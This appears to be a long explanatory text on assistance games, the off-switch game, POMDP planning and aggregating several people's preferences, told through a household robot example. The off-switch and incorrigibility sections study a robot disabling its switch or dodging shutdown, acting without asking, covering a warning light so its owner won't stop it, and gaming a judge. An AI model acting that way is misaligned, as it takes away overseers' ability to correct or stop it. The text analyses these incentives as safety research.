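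The example of Ruth's robot shows where the advantage comes from. Ruth is at work until six and cannot answer messages. The robot has time for one job before she gets home and one after. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting the papers filed. Filing them earns the usual +1 if she does and −1 if she doesn't. Dusting the shelves earns 0.2 whatever she wants.

- If the designer freezes the robot's belief at 0.6, filing is worth 0.2 and dusting is worth 0.2, for a total of 0.4 in either order.
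- If the robot has to wait until six to finish learning before it does anything, it has time for only one job. It files if she says yes and dusts if she says no, for 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.
- If it can act while it learns, it dusts first, asks her at six, and files only if she says yes, for 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

The last robot does the useful job that doesn't require an answer and postpones the job that does. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses this strategy in general. It holds the human's policy fixed and assumes that the agent will learn the true reward function after some delay. Until then, the agent's best policy balances the reward it expects against its ability to serve other reward functions that might turn out to be correct.

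*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) tested joint learning and acting with two trained agents on a grid. One agent, the principal, is given the task, and the other, the assistant, must infer it during the episode. By the end of training in one experiment, the assistant's actions earned nearly all of the joint reward, so it had learned to infer the task and complete it alone. In a harder experiment, which tested whether the assistant would seek information it could not initially observe, it earned 1.9 of an average joint reward of 4.7. These assistants learned from a trained partner, which is easier to adapt to than a person with her own habits.

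*AssistanceZero* (2025) also claims that assistance games remove incentives for deception. The reward depends on what the person wants, not on her ratings, so the agent gains nothing from a good rating for bad work. Agents trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate users, and assistance games solve this problem only if developers can train an agent on a reward that neither they nor the agent can observe. To do that, developers would have to simulate people whose preferences they know, and the simulation might be wrong.

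### People who are still finding out what they like

Assistance games assume that the human knows θ. But Ruth may not know whether she would prefer her papers in date order or by subject until she has lived with both. Her preferences don't change as she learns this, unlike those of a person whom the agent persuades.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. In each round Ruth asks for an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. Ruth then experiences the reward, which the robot never sees. Regret here is measured against always choosing the best arm.

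If Ruth already knows what she likes and merely makes slips, helping her is easy. The robot pulls whichever arm she has asked for most often. When she asks for the best arm with probability f* and another arm i with probability fᵢ, the expected regret never exceeds

Σ (gap in reward between the best arm and arm i) ÷ (√f* − √fᵢ)²

With two arms, this bound is 5 times the gap if she asks for the better arm 80% of the time, and about 49 times the gap if she asks for it 60% of the time. The bound stays the same however long they play, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem the regret of even the best strategies grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

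The same robot can fail badly if Ruth is still learning. Suppose she knows that date order suits her on 45% of days. Filing by subject would suit her on 80%, but she has never tried it and guesses 50%. When she tries it, there is a one in five chance that the first day goes badly. If she started with no idea of the true figure, a bad day lowers her estimate to one third, so she returns to date order. The robot sees her ask for date order every day and soon settles on it too, so neither ever finds out that she is losing 0.35 a day on average.

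Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can avoid this if Ruth most often asks for the arm with the best average so far. The robot has to try every arm now and then, at a rate that falls towards zero, and otherwise choose the arm she has asked for most often. Their trained robots explored on her behalf when they modelled her as a learner, then watched what she asked for and stuck with the best arm, while robots that assumed she already knew her preferences didn't explore.

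A better learner is not always easier to help. One crude strategy is to repeat a request after a good day and switch after a bad one. If Ruth did this on her own, she would end up with date order on 27% of days indefinitely, because one day in five is bad even with the better arrangement, and she would switch after each bad day. But the robot can infer from each request whether the previous day was good. When rewards are simply good or bad, this lets it do as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly. A more sensible learner, who does not switch after a single bad day, would give the robot less information.

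The model is harder to solve than an ordinary assistance game because the robot needs beliefs about Ruth's beliefs about her preferences. In *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, the paper's first author wrote that almost nobody in AI safety had built on it, because assistance games are too hard to apply to large models. The first author also called them not very fruitful as theory, which seems too harsh given the later results on correction and deference.

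### Letting a person switch the agent off

A robot that pursues any fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it usually cannot achieve the goal afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, and it does not know U. It can:

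- disable the switch and act, for U;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person either allows it, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0;
- switch itself off, for 0.

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is then

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0) }

The expected gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U, the action's value to the person, could be either positive or negative. If Ruth's robot is 60% sure that she wants a pile filed, and filing it is worth 1 if she does and −1 if she doesn't, then acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6, because she will stop the robot if it is wrong. This result is a case of the theorem about free questions, where the answer is Ruth's choice whether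 to switch the robot off.

The incentive depends on whether U influences the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the incentive disappears if the robot treats the human as an ordinary part of the environment, like lightning that might strike the power supply. But in the 2016 model of Abel and colleagues, Ruth is part of the environment and her behaviour still depends on her hidden preferences, so their agent would wait as well.

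People also press switches by mistake. If Ruth makes the wrong decision with probability e, and the robot believes with probability p that filing is right, then waiting is worth p − e and acting at once is worth 2p − 1. For p of at least 0.5, the robot waits only if

e < 1 − p

The agent defers to the person only if it estimates that she is less likely to be wrong than it is. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a large red off switch.

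For a normally distributed belief about U with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² E[dπ/dU] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that she allows the action, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more valuable when the robot is more uncertain and when her decision responds more strongly to U. It is less valuable when she is likely to overrule a guess the robot has good reason to make. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

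### Confidence and error

The condition e < 1 − p implies that the robot defers less as it learns. After seeing Ruth file three piles herself, a robot that started at even odds and assumes b = 1 gives "file" a probability of 0.95. It will then override her if it expects her to misuse the switch more than about one time in twenty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) likewise conclude in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that when a person has limited rationality, an AI system leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about that person's utility.

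One reply is that a robot with a correct model should stop deferring at this point, since it is more likely to be right than she is. A designer could keep it permanently unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The designer should therefore give it as much uncertainty as the evidence warrants. This is reasonable advice if the robot's model is correct, but an off switch is most useful when the model is wrong.

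*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot knows that it is unsure of θ, but there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes it calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever θ is. It can learn θ from the human's orders and still take the risky action.

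The disaster happens in 5% of games and lowers the expected total by 2.5. The other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so the human is better off not playing. Adding a shutdown command changes nothing, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

Carey then made the robot obey shutdown commands automatically. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, so the game's value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which the shutdown command is unavailable, the faulty version takes it, and the game's value is negative again. Giving the robot compensating reward for accepting shutdown, as in Armstrong's indifference method, works if avoiding the switch is slightly worse for the robot and fails if avoiding it is slightly better.

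Another proposal, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, is for the robot to follow orders at first and check whether its model predicts them. Carey replied that each such test detects only some kinds of error and leaves the robot uncorrectable if it has others.

Carey's argument doesn't depend on the invented probabilities and losses in the games, although a rarer or milder error would leave the games worth playing. The theorem about the off switch assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers, and doubt about θ won't help if the mistake is in the formula that uses θ. Carey therefore recommends designs whose obedience depends on less of the system being correct, such as one small, verified module. The robot that avoided its switch shows that this module would also need protection from the rest of the system.

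### When each knows something the other does not

Even with a correct model and a perfectly rational human, a robot may have good reason not to wait if it has information that she lacks. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant obtains some code that works on one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

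| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is 2. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She can follow the same rule, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

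If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer to the human without loss. The same holds if the human already knows everything the assistant knows.

Partial improvements in what the human can see or what the assistant can tell her can make the assistant less likely to wait for her decision. In a variant with three operating-system versions, a human who sees only the first digit of the version number gets a payoff of 1, and the assistant always waits. If she sees the full number, the payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking. Letting the assistant send one extra message can also change it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

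Each of these changes is an improvement by the human's own preferences, or at least does no harm. But they are dangerous in light of Carey's objection, because if the reward function contains an error, nobody can stop an assistant that acts unasked because it has more information.

The results so far assume that the human takes the assistant's policy into account when she interprets its behaviour. Garber and colleagues also considered a human who bases her decisions only on what she observes herself. In that case, giving her more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant may prefer to keep her less informed. They compare this to a 2024 finding by Emmons and colleagues that an assistant in an assistance game can have an incentive to tamper with what the human observes.

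The claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception needs qualifying. Suppose Ruth's robot is scanning her papers when a warning light comes on. The robot is confident that the warning is false, but Ruth would switch the robot off if she saw the light. Because they share a reward, the robot can expect to serve her by covering the light. If the robot is wrong about the warning, it has hidden the evidence that would have led her to stop it.

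## Computing a policy

Ruth's robot uses Bayes' rule to form its belief about what she wants, but it still has to find the policy that makes the best use of that belief. In Cake or Death, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. A robot that looks after a whole house needs a general POMDP solver, and theorists have proved strict limits on what any solver can do.

### What no solver can guarantee

A computer can solve an MDP, where the agent sees the state, in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Hiding the state makes the problem much harder, and how much harder depends on how long the agent acts.

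If the agent acts forever, the problem is undecidable, as Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999. No program can correctly decide, for every such POMDP and target value, whether some policy exceeds the target. This matters less if the agent discounts later rewards, because a solver can then get arbitrarily close to the best value by planning far enough ahead. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, everything after step n is worth at most 0.99ⁿ ÷ 0.01, which falls below 0.01 once n reaches 917. Without discounting, there is no such cut-off, and even approximate answers are uncomputable in general.

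If the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, the problem is decidable, because a computer could in principle try every policy. But it is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Almost all computer scientists expect such problems to need more than polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

Suppose Ruth responds each evening with either a complaint or silence. Over 20 evenings, a policy must specify an action for each of 2,097,150 possible histories. But if the robot files a pile every evening, only the number of complaints affects its belief, so it needs to consider at most 230 combinations of evening and belief. Computing a policy is easy here because many histories lead to the same belief, and it is hard when few do.

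A designer might settle for a nearly optimal policy. Abel and colleagues observed that some learning algorithms for MDPs get close to optimal behaviour, with high probability, after a polynomial number of steps. They proposed looking for POMDP solvers with similar error bounds, so that the agent "never strays too far from optimal ethical behavior". However, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk had already ruled out a general guarantee of this kind in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011). They proved that unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time (P = PSPACE), no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the value of the best policy to within a fixed percentage, however large.

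The proof uses a game in which the agent sets every other variable of a logical formula to true or false, and coin tosses set the rest. The agent earns 1 if the formula comes out true. One can translate any problem in PSPACE into such a game so that the agent's best chance of winning is above 99.9% if the answer to the problem is yes, and below 0.1% if it is no. An algorithm guaranteed to find at least 1% of the best value would report at least 0.0099 in the first case and at most 0.001 in the second, so it would solve the original problem.

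Allowing a fixed margin of error instead of a percentage does not help. If the designer multiplies every reward by a million, an algorithm that is accurate to within 1 on the new scale is accurate to within a millionth on the original.

These are worst-case results. Lusena and colleagues note that fast algorithms may do well on many POMDPs, and suggest that experiments may be the best way to judge them. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is fair if "perfect" means optimal in every possible problem, but it does not show that a particular household is too complicated. The same paper cites a finding that a computer can check in linear time whether a plan obeys a set of duties, while the equivalent check for utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete, which favours rule-based designs.

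### What an error bound would allow

Even if a solver came with an error bound, the bound would apply to expected value, which is an average. In Cake or Death with a free question, a truthful companion and a penalty of 2 for killing wrongly, the best policy is worth 2. Suppose an agent asks and obeys, except that it kills anyway one time in a hundred when it hears "cake". Its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.01 × (1 + 2) = 0.015, less than 1% of the optimal value, but a million such agents would wrongly kill people on about 5,000 occasions.

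With a penalty of 296, each wrongful killing loses 297, and the same 1% bound would permit wrongful killings on at most 67 occasions in a million. The bound therefore protects people only as far as the utility function penalizes harming them. An average also does not show how the loss is distributed. A mean loss of 0.02 per household could be a minor nuisance in every home or a loss of 20,000 in one home out of a million.

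A stricter bound would limit the loss separately under each candidate utility function, or limit the probability of the worst outcomes. The first is often impossible to achieve, because an agent that can't see the state can't do nearly as well in every state as an agent that can see it.

### Assuming that all doubt will vanish

Practical solvers give up the general guarantee. A well-known shortcut called QMDP comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It solves the problem as if the agent could see the state, which is an ordinary MDP, and then averages the resulting values over the agent's belief:

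Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q*(s, a)

Here Q*(s, a) is the optimal value in that MDP. QMDP accounts for the agent's current uncertainty but assumes that all of it will disappear after the next action, whatever that action is.

Adding a "wait" action to Cake or Death illustrates the problem. The action earns no reward, reveals nothing and leaves the state unchanged. Future rewards are not discounted.

| Action | Value if "cake" | Value if "death" | QMDP score at even odds |
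|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Wait | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Waiting and asking both score 2, since QMDP assumes the agent will know the answer after either action. If asking carries any penalty c, it scores 2 − c, so the agent waits. Its belief is still 50–50 afterwards, so it repeats the calculation, waits again, and never earns any reward. Discounting doesn't prevent this. With γ = 0.99, waiting scores 1.98 and is still the best action.

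Without the "wait" action, QMDP happens to give the right answer, because a truthful companion really does remove all doubt. But if the companion answers at random, asking still scores 2 − c, so the agent will keep asking forever as long as c is below 0.5.

QMDP is more useful as a check. It assumes the agent will see the state, which can only help, so its best score is an upper bound on the true optimal value. The value of any policy the designer can evaluate is a lower bound, and that policy falls short of optimal by at most the gap between the two. Here the upper bound is 2 and asking first is worth 2 − c, so asking first is within c of optimal. This is the sort of error bound Abel and colleagues wanted, but it covers only one problem at a time, and there is no guarantee that a solver will narrow the gap quickly.

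### Planning for sampled beliefs

An exact solver builds longer plans from shorter ones by choosing a first action and then a shorter plan to follow after each possible observation. With three actions and three observations, there are 3 one-step plans, 3 × 3³ = 81 two-step plans, and 3 × 81³ = 1,594,323 three-step plans. Solvers can discard plans that are not best at any belief, but the computation still grows exponentially in the worst case.

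Point-based methods keep only the plans that are best at a selected set of beliefs. Pineau (2004) developed this approach in a doctoral thesis on planning under uncertainty, with robots as a main application. Spaan's *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* surveys techniques for computing policies from a model.

Suppose asking in Cake or Death carries a penalty of 0.1, and the solver uses the beliefs 0, 0.5 and 1 in "death". In the first round, baking is best at 0 and killing is best at 0.5 and 1. In the second, the solver evaluates asking at 0.5. An answer of "cake" moves the belief to 0, where the best plan from the first round is baking, and an answer of "death" moves it to 1, where the best plan is killing. Asking and then acting on the answer is worth 1.9, so the solver keeps that plan.

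If the solver had used only the beliefs 0 and 1, it would never have found the plan to ask, because an agent that is already certain gains nothing by asking. The solver would have kept only baking and killing, and its agent would kill three people at a belief of 0.5.

The error depends on how closely the sampled beliefs cover those that can arise. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every belief that can arise is within distance δ of a sampled one, where distance is the sum of the differences in probability. Each round of planning then loses at most δ ÷ (1 − γ), and the total loss over all rounds is at most δ ÷ (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, the total is at most 0.1. If the agent sees everything except which of two utility functions is correct, its belief is one number, and 1,001 points spaced 0.001 apart are enough for each visible situation. With ten candidate utility functions,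 a grid with the same spacing has about 3 × 10²¹ points.

So the structure of the ethical POMDP can help in computing a policy, as Abel and colleagues hoped, but only when the designer considers few utility functions and the agent can observe most of the other relevant facts. Solvers for larger problems sample beliefs that the agent seems likely to reach, so their plans may be poor for a person who behaves unusually.

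### Searching from the current belief

An agent can plan from its current belief instead of computing a policy for every belief in advance. POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, does this by building a tree of possible futures. It repeatedly draws a hidden state from the current belief and simulates a sequence of actions and observations from that state. It records the average reward that follows each action after each history, and more often tries actions that have high averages or have been tried less. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average, observes what happens and searches again.

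In Cake or Death, about half the simulations start in the "death" state, and asking in one of these returns the answer "death". Every simulation that reaches this answer started in the same state, so killing averages 3 there. Averaged over both answers, asking is worth about 2. Waiting leaves the two kinds of simulation mixed, so the search does not count it as a way to learn. A search that planned separately for each sampled state and averaged the results would have the same flaw as QMDP.

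The search can miss rare but serious possibilities. Suppose an action earns 1 under nearly every utility function but loses a million under one that the agent considers 1 in 10,000 likely. The action's expected value is about −99. A search that samples 1,000 states has about a 90% chance of missing that utility function, in which case it will recommend the action. If designers know which possibilities are dangerous, they can reduce the risk by sampling those more often and giving each of those samples less weight.

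### An assistant that cannot see the blueprint

*AssistanceZero* applied tree search to a much larger problem. In its version of the video game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person sees the blueprint. Placing or removing a block gives a reward of 1 if correct and −1 if incorrect. There are more than 20,000 possible actions and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

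The project first fixed a model of the person, which turns the assistance game into a POMDP. It then tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error. The assistant had to learn to guess the blueprint and act on its guesses at the same time, from rewards that also depended on the person's actions. Early in training it learned mainly that touching blocks tends to lose reward, so it ended up building almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but according to the paper, such an assistant might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself.

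The new algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess, with a neural network that has four outputs:

- how promising each of the assistant's actions is;
- how much reward is likely to follow;
- what the person will probably do next;
- which type of block the blueprint probably has at each location.

During a search, the algorithm picks an action for the assistant, samples an action for the person from the third output, and estimates the reward by averaging over the fourth output. The network then makes new predictions that account for the simulated actions. The network doesn't have to list 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints, because a probability for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations takes only 11,000 numbers. Training then moves the network's choices towards those of the search, and its predictions towards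 what happened.

The table gives results for 1,000 games with a simulated person on houses that were not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | — |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

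The last row suggests that most of the heavy computation can happen before the assistant interacts with anyone. By the end of training, the network had learned what it could from the search.

The choice of simulated person also affected how well the assistants performed. One candidate, which approximated the noisily rational person of inverse reinforcement learning, predicted real people's actions badly. It completed 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people completed 80%. Assistants trained with purely reward-maximising models of people performed worst. The best results came from models that combined search with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 games. One of these simulated people needed 245 building actions alone and 179 with AssistanceZero's help. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced the number only to 241.

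Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked that when they corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

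This is good evidence that approximate solvers can handle very large sets of goals. It is weaker evidence about ethics, since every participant had a complete blueprint that never changed, and anyone could remove a wrong block. The algorithm also has no error bound, so a designer would have to test it again for each new kind of task.

### A guarantee for repeated games

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved a bound for a simpler game that a person and an assistant play over T rounds. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only her action and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. A joint policy consists of her action for each preference and the assistant's response to each action. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, joint policies.

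They compare what the pair earns with a fraction α of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned in hindsight:

regret = α × (total reward of the best joint policy) − (total reward of the pair)

Their algorithms run in polynomial time and achieve α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as T^(1/2) if the players agree beforehand on a code that uses sequences of her actions to tell the assistant which policy to adopt. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per round after a million rounds is about 0.03 at the first rate and 0.001 at the second. But with constants included and five actions per player, the leading term at the first rate is 25 × T^(3/4), which is more than the pair could collect in reward until T passes about 390,000. Including the logarithms raises that threshold.

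The fraction 1 − 1/e comes from diminishing returns. Suppose Ruth has k gestures and the robot must attach one tidying routine to each, so that together they satisfy as many of her possible wishes as they can. The designer could choose the routines one at a time, each time adding the routine that satisfies the most new wishes. Each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best total. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best total. This is never more than 1/e, so the chosen routines achieve at least 1 − 1/e of the best total. The algorithms in the paper handle a more general version of this problem.

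Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a useful bound with a larger fraction unless RP = NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and RP contains those that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with errors in only one direction. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. The proof uses the choice of routines just described, for which Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard.

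A 63% guarantee may be of little use in ethics, because its strength depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Suppose a catastrophe scores 0, leaving Ruth's papers alone scores 0.9 and filing them perfectly scores 1. A robot that files perfectly in 63.2% of rounds and causes a catastrophe in the rest meets the guarantee, although it would score higher by always leaving the papers alone. The algorithm might do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

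The theorem also depends on several assumptions about the players:

- Preferences may change between rounds, but the whole sequence is fixed before play. If an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier rounds, there are games with only two human actions in which any pair of learners loses at least a sixth of a point per round on average. The guarantee therefore does not cover a robot that changes what Ruth wants.
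- The person follows a learning algorithm. She calculates a good joint policy from her past preferences, plays her own half, and changes it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Most of the planning falls to her.
- The assistant sees the reward after each round, which the 2016 agent never does. If the reward were Ruth's rating, the assistant could have the usual incentive to influence her ratings.

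Each round also stands alone, so the assistant cannot do lasting damage that affects later rounds.

### From building blocks to chat

*AssistanceZero* outlines how developers could train a language model in the same way. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, who knows the task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. For a programming assistant, the hidden goal could be a set of tests the code must pass.

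The reward would depend on the whole conversation, so an assistant could gain by asking a question early. CLARITI, the model trained to ask questions before software tasks, also learned from a simulated user, but its training rewarded good questions. This proposal would reward the finished task instead.

The proposal also aims to reduce deception, because the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user if the judge could still see that the task was incomplete. But the assistant could then gain by fooling the judge. Hidden tests are harder to fool, though they cover only what their writer thought to test.

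## Several people and several moral theories

Ruth's brother Sam has moved in, and he wants to eat at the kitchen table that she covers with papers. Whether or not the robot clears the table, one of them will be unhappy, so it could know exactly what both of them want and still not know what to do.

Abel and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest two ways to handle it. One person could be the agent's only teacher and take responsibility for what it does, or the agent could learn everyone's preferences and maximise some combination of them.

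The 2016 model applies to a single teacher without changes. If Ruth is the teacher, u is her utility function, and Sam's dinner matters only as much as she cares about it. That may be acceptable for a robot she bought for her own kitchen, but it is harder to defend on a hospital ward, where most of the people affected had no say in who taught the robot.

In principle, the correct ethical utility function can also combine several people's utility functions, with the hidden state containing one for each person. The agent then has more to learn, since ten candidate functions for each of five people make 100,000 possibilities. But the agent can't learn how to combine Ruth's and Sam's preferences from evidence about what they want, so the designer has to supply the rule.

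### Weighted sums

The usual rule multiplies each person's utility by a weight and adds up the results:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took adding up people's welfare for granted, and they credit the economist John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it. His social aggregation theorem of 1955 assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. If the group also prefers one option to another whenever some member does and no member has the opposite preference, all the weights can be positive.

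Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a geometric argument for a closely related result. Each of the robot's policies is a point on a graph, with Ruth's expected utility on one axis and Sam's on the other. The robot can choose between two policies by tossing a biased coin, and adjusting the bias lets it reach any point on the line between them, so the points it can reach form a shape with no dents. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other, so its point must lie on the outer edge. Any such point has a straight line through it that leaves the whole shape on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights for which the policy is best.

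The assumption about how the group ranks gambles is open to dispute. Suppose the robot has time to iron one shirt before work, and Ruth and Sam each value having their own shirt ironed at 1. With equal weights, ironing Ruth's shirt and tossing a coin to decide whose to iron are both worth 1. Many people would say the coin toss is fairer, but the sum doesn't reflect this unless fairness is already part of what Ruth and Sam want.

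Even if we accept the theorem, it does not determine what the weights should be. Suppose the robot can clear the whole table, half of it or none of it.

| | Ruth | Sam | Sum | Sum with Sam's utilities × 5 | Sum with Sam's utilities ÷ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the table | 0 | 10 | 10 | **50** | 2 |
| Clear half | 7 | 6 | **13** | 37 | 8.2 |
| Leave it | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |

Each scale for Sam's utilities leads to a different choice, although his preferences are the same on all of them. His behaviour is also the same on every scale, so the robot cannot learn which column to use by watching him.

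Another rule is to maximise the utility of whoever is worst off. This rule is even more sensitive to how the designer writes down the utilities. Adding 10 to all of Sam's utilities doesn't change which option has the highest sum, but it changes the best option under this rule from clearing half the table to leaving it alone.

To choose a scale, someone has to compare how much a cleared table matters to Sam with how much her papers matter to Ruth. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, says that many modern economists reject such comparisons. He defends them, partly by using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a common unit. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that comparing people's well-being is the most promising way to avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method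 of combining rankings alone can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

To avoid the comparison, a designer could score everyone's worst option 0 and their best option 1. Clearing half the table then wins, with 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. But suppose the robot could also shred the papers, which is worth −90 to Ruth and 0 to Sam. Ruth's scale now runs from −90 to 10, so clearing the whole table scores 0.9 for her and leaving it scores 1. Adding this option, which neither of them wants, makes the robot clear the whole table, with a total of 1.9.

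### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. Andrew Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied what happens when they disagree. MIRI announced this work on "negotiable reinforcement learning" in *New paper* (2017).

In the main example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this second policy before they see the cake.

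No fixed weights produce this behaviour. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the robot compares 30r for giving Alice the cake, 20 for splitting it and 30(1 − r) for giving it to Bob. It splits the cake when r is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives it all to whoever has the larger weight, whatever the colour. At exactly one third, it is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it to Bob, so it could let the colour decide, but Alice would never get more than 20.

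Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal agent has to evaluate each person's utility using that person's own beliefs, and weight it in proportion to

wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations so far)

wᵢ is person i's initial weight, and Pᵢ is the probability that person assigned to what the agent has since observed, given its actions. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, her weight rises to 0.9 and his falls to 0.1. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, and splitting it scores 20. If Alice and Bob had been only 60% sure of their predictions, her weight would have risen to 0.6, and the robot would have split the cake. When everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay constant and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

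The update has the same form as Bayes' rule, so an ordinary POMDP solver can handle it. The designer imagines that a coin toss, biased by the initial weights, decides whether the agent is in Alice's version of the world with her utility function or in Bob's version with his. The probability the agent assigns to each outcome is then the weight it gives that person.

Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this on a simulated frozen lake. One owner wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves always work. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that moves fail one time in five. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The second owner had given that run of successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about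 0.17, so the first owner's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, and so permanently lost all influence over the agent.

Desai and colleagues also estimated what the second owner, who lost out, expected at each step. These expectations held up until the agent turned, then fell sharply. An owner in that position has a strong reason to withdraw, so the arrangement works only if neither owner can.

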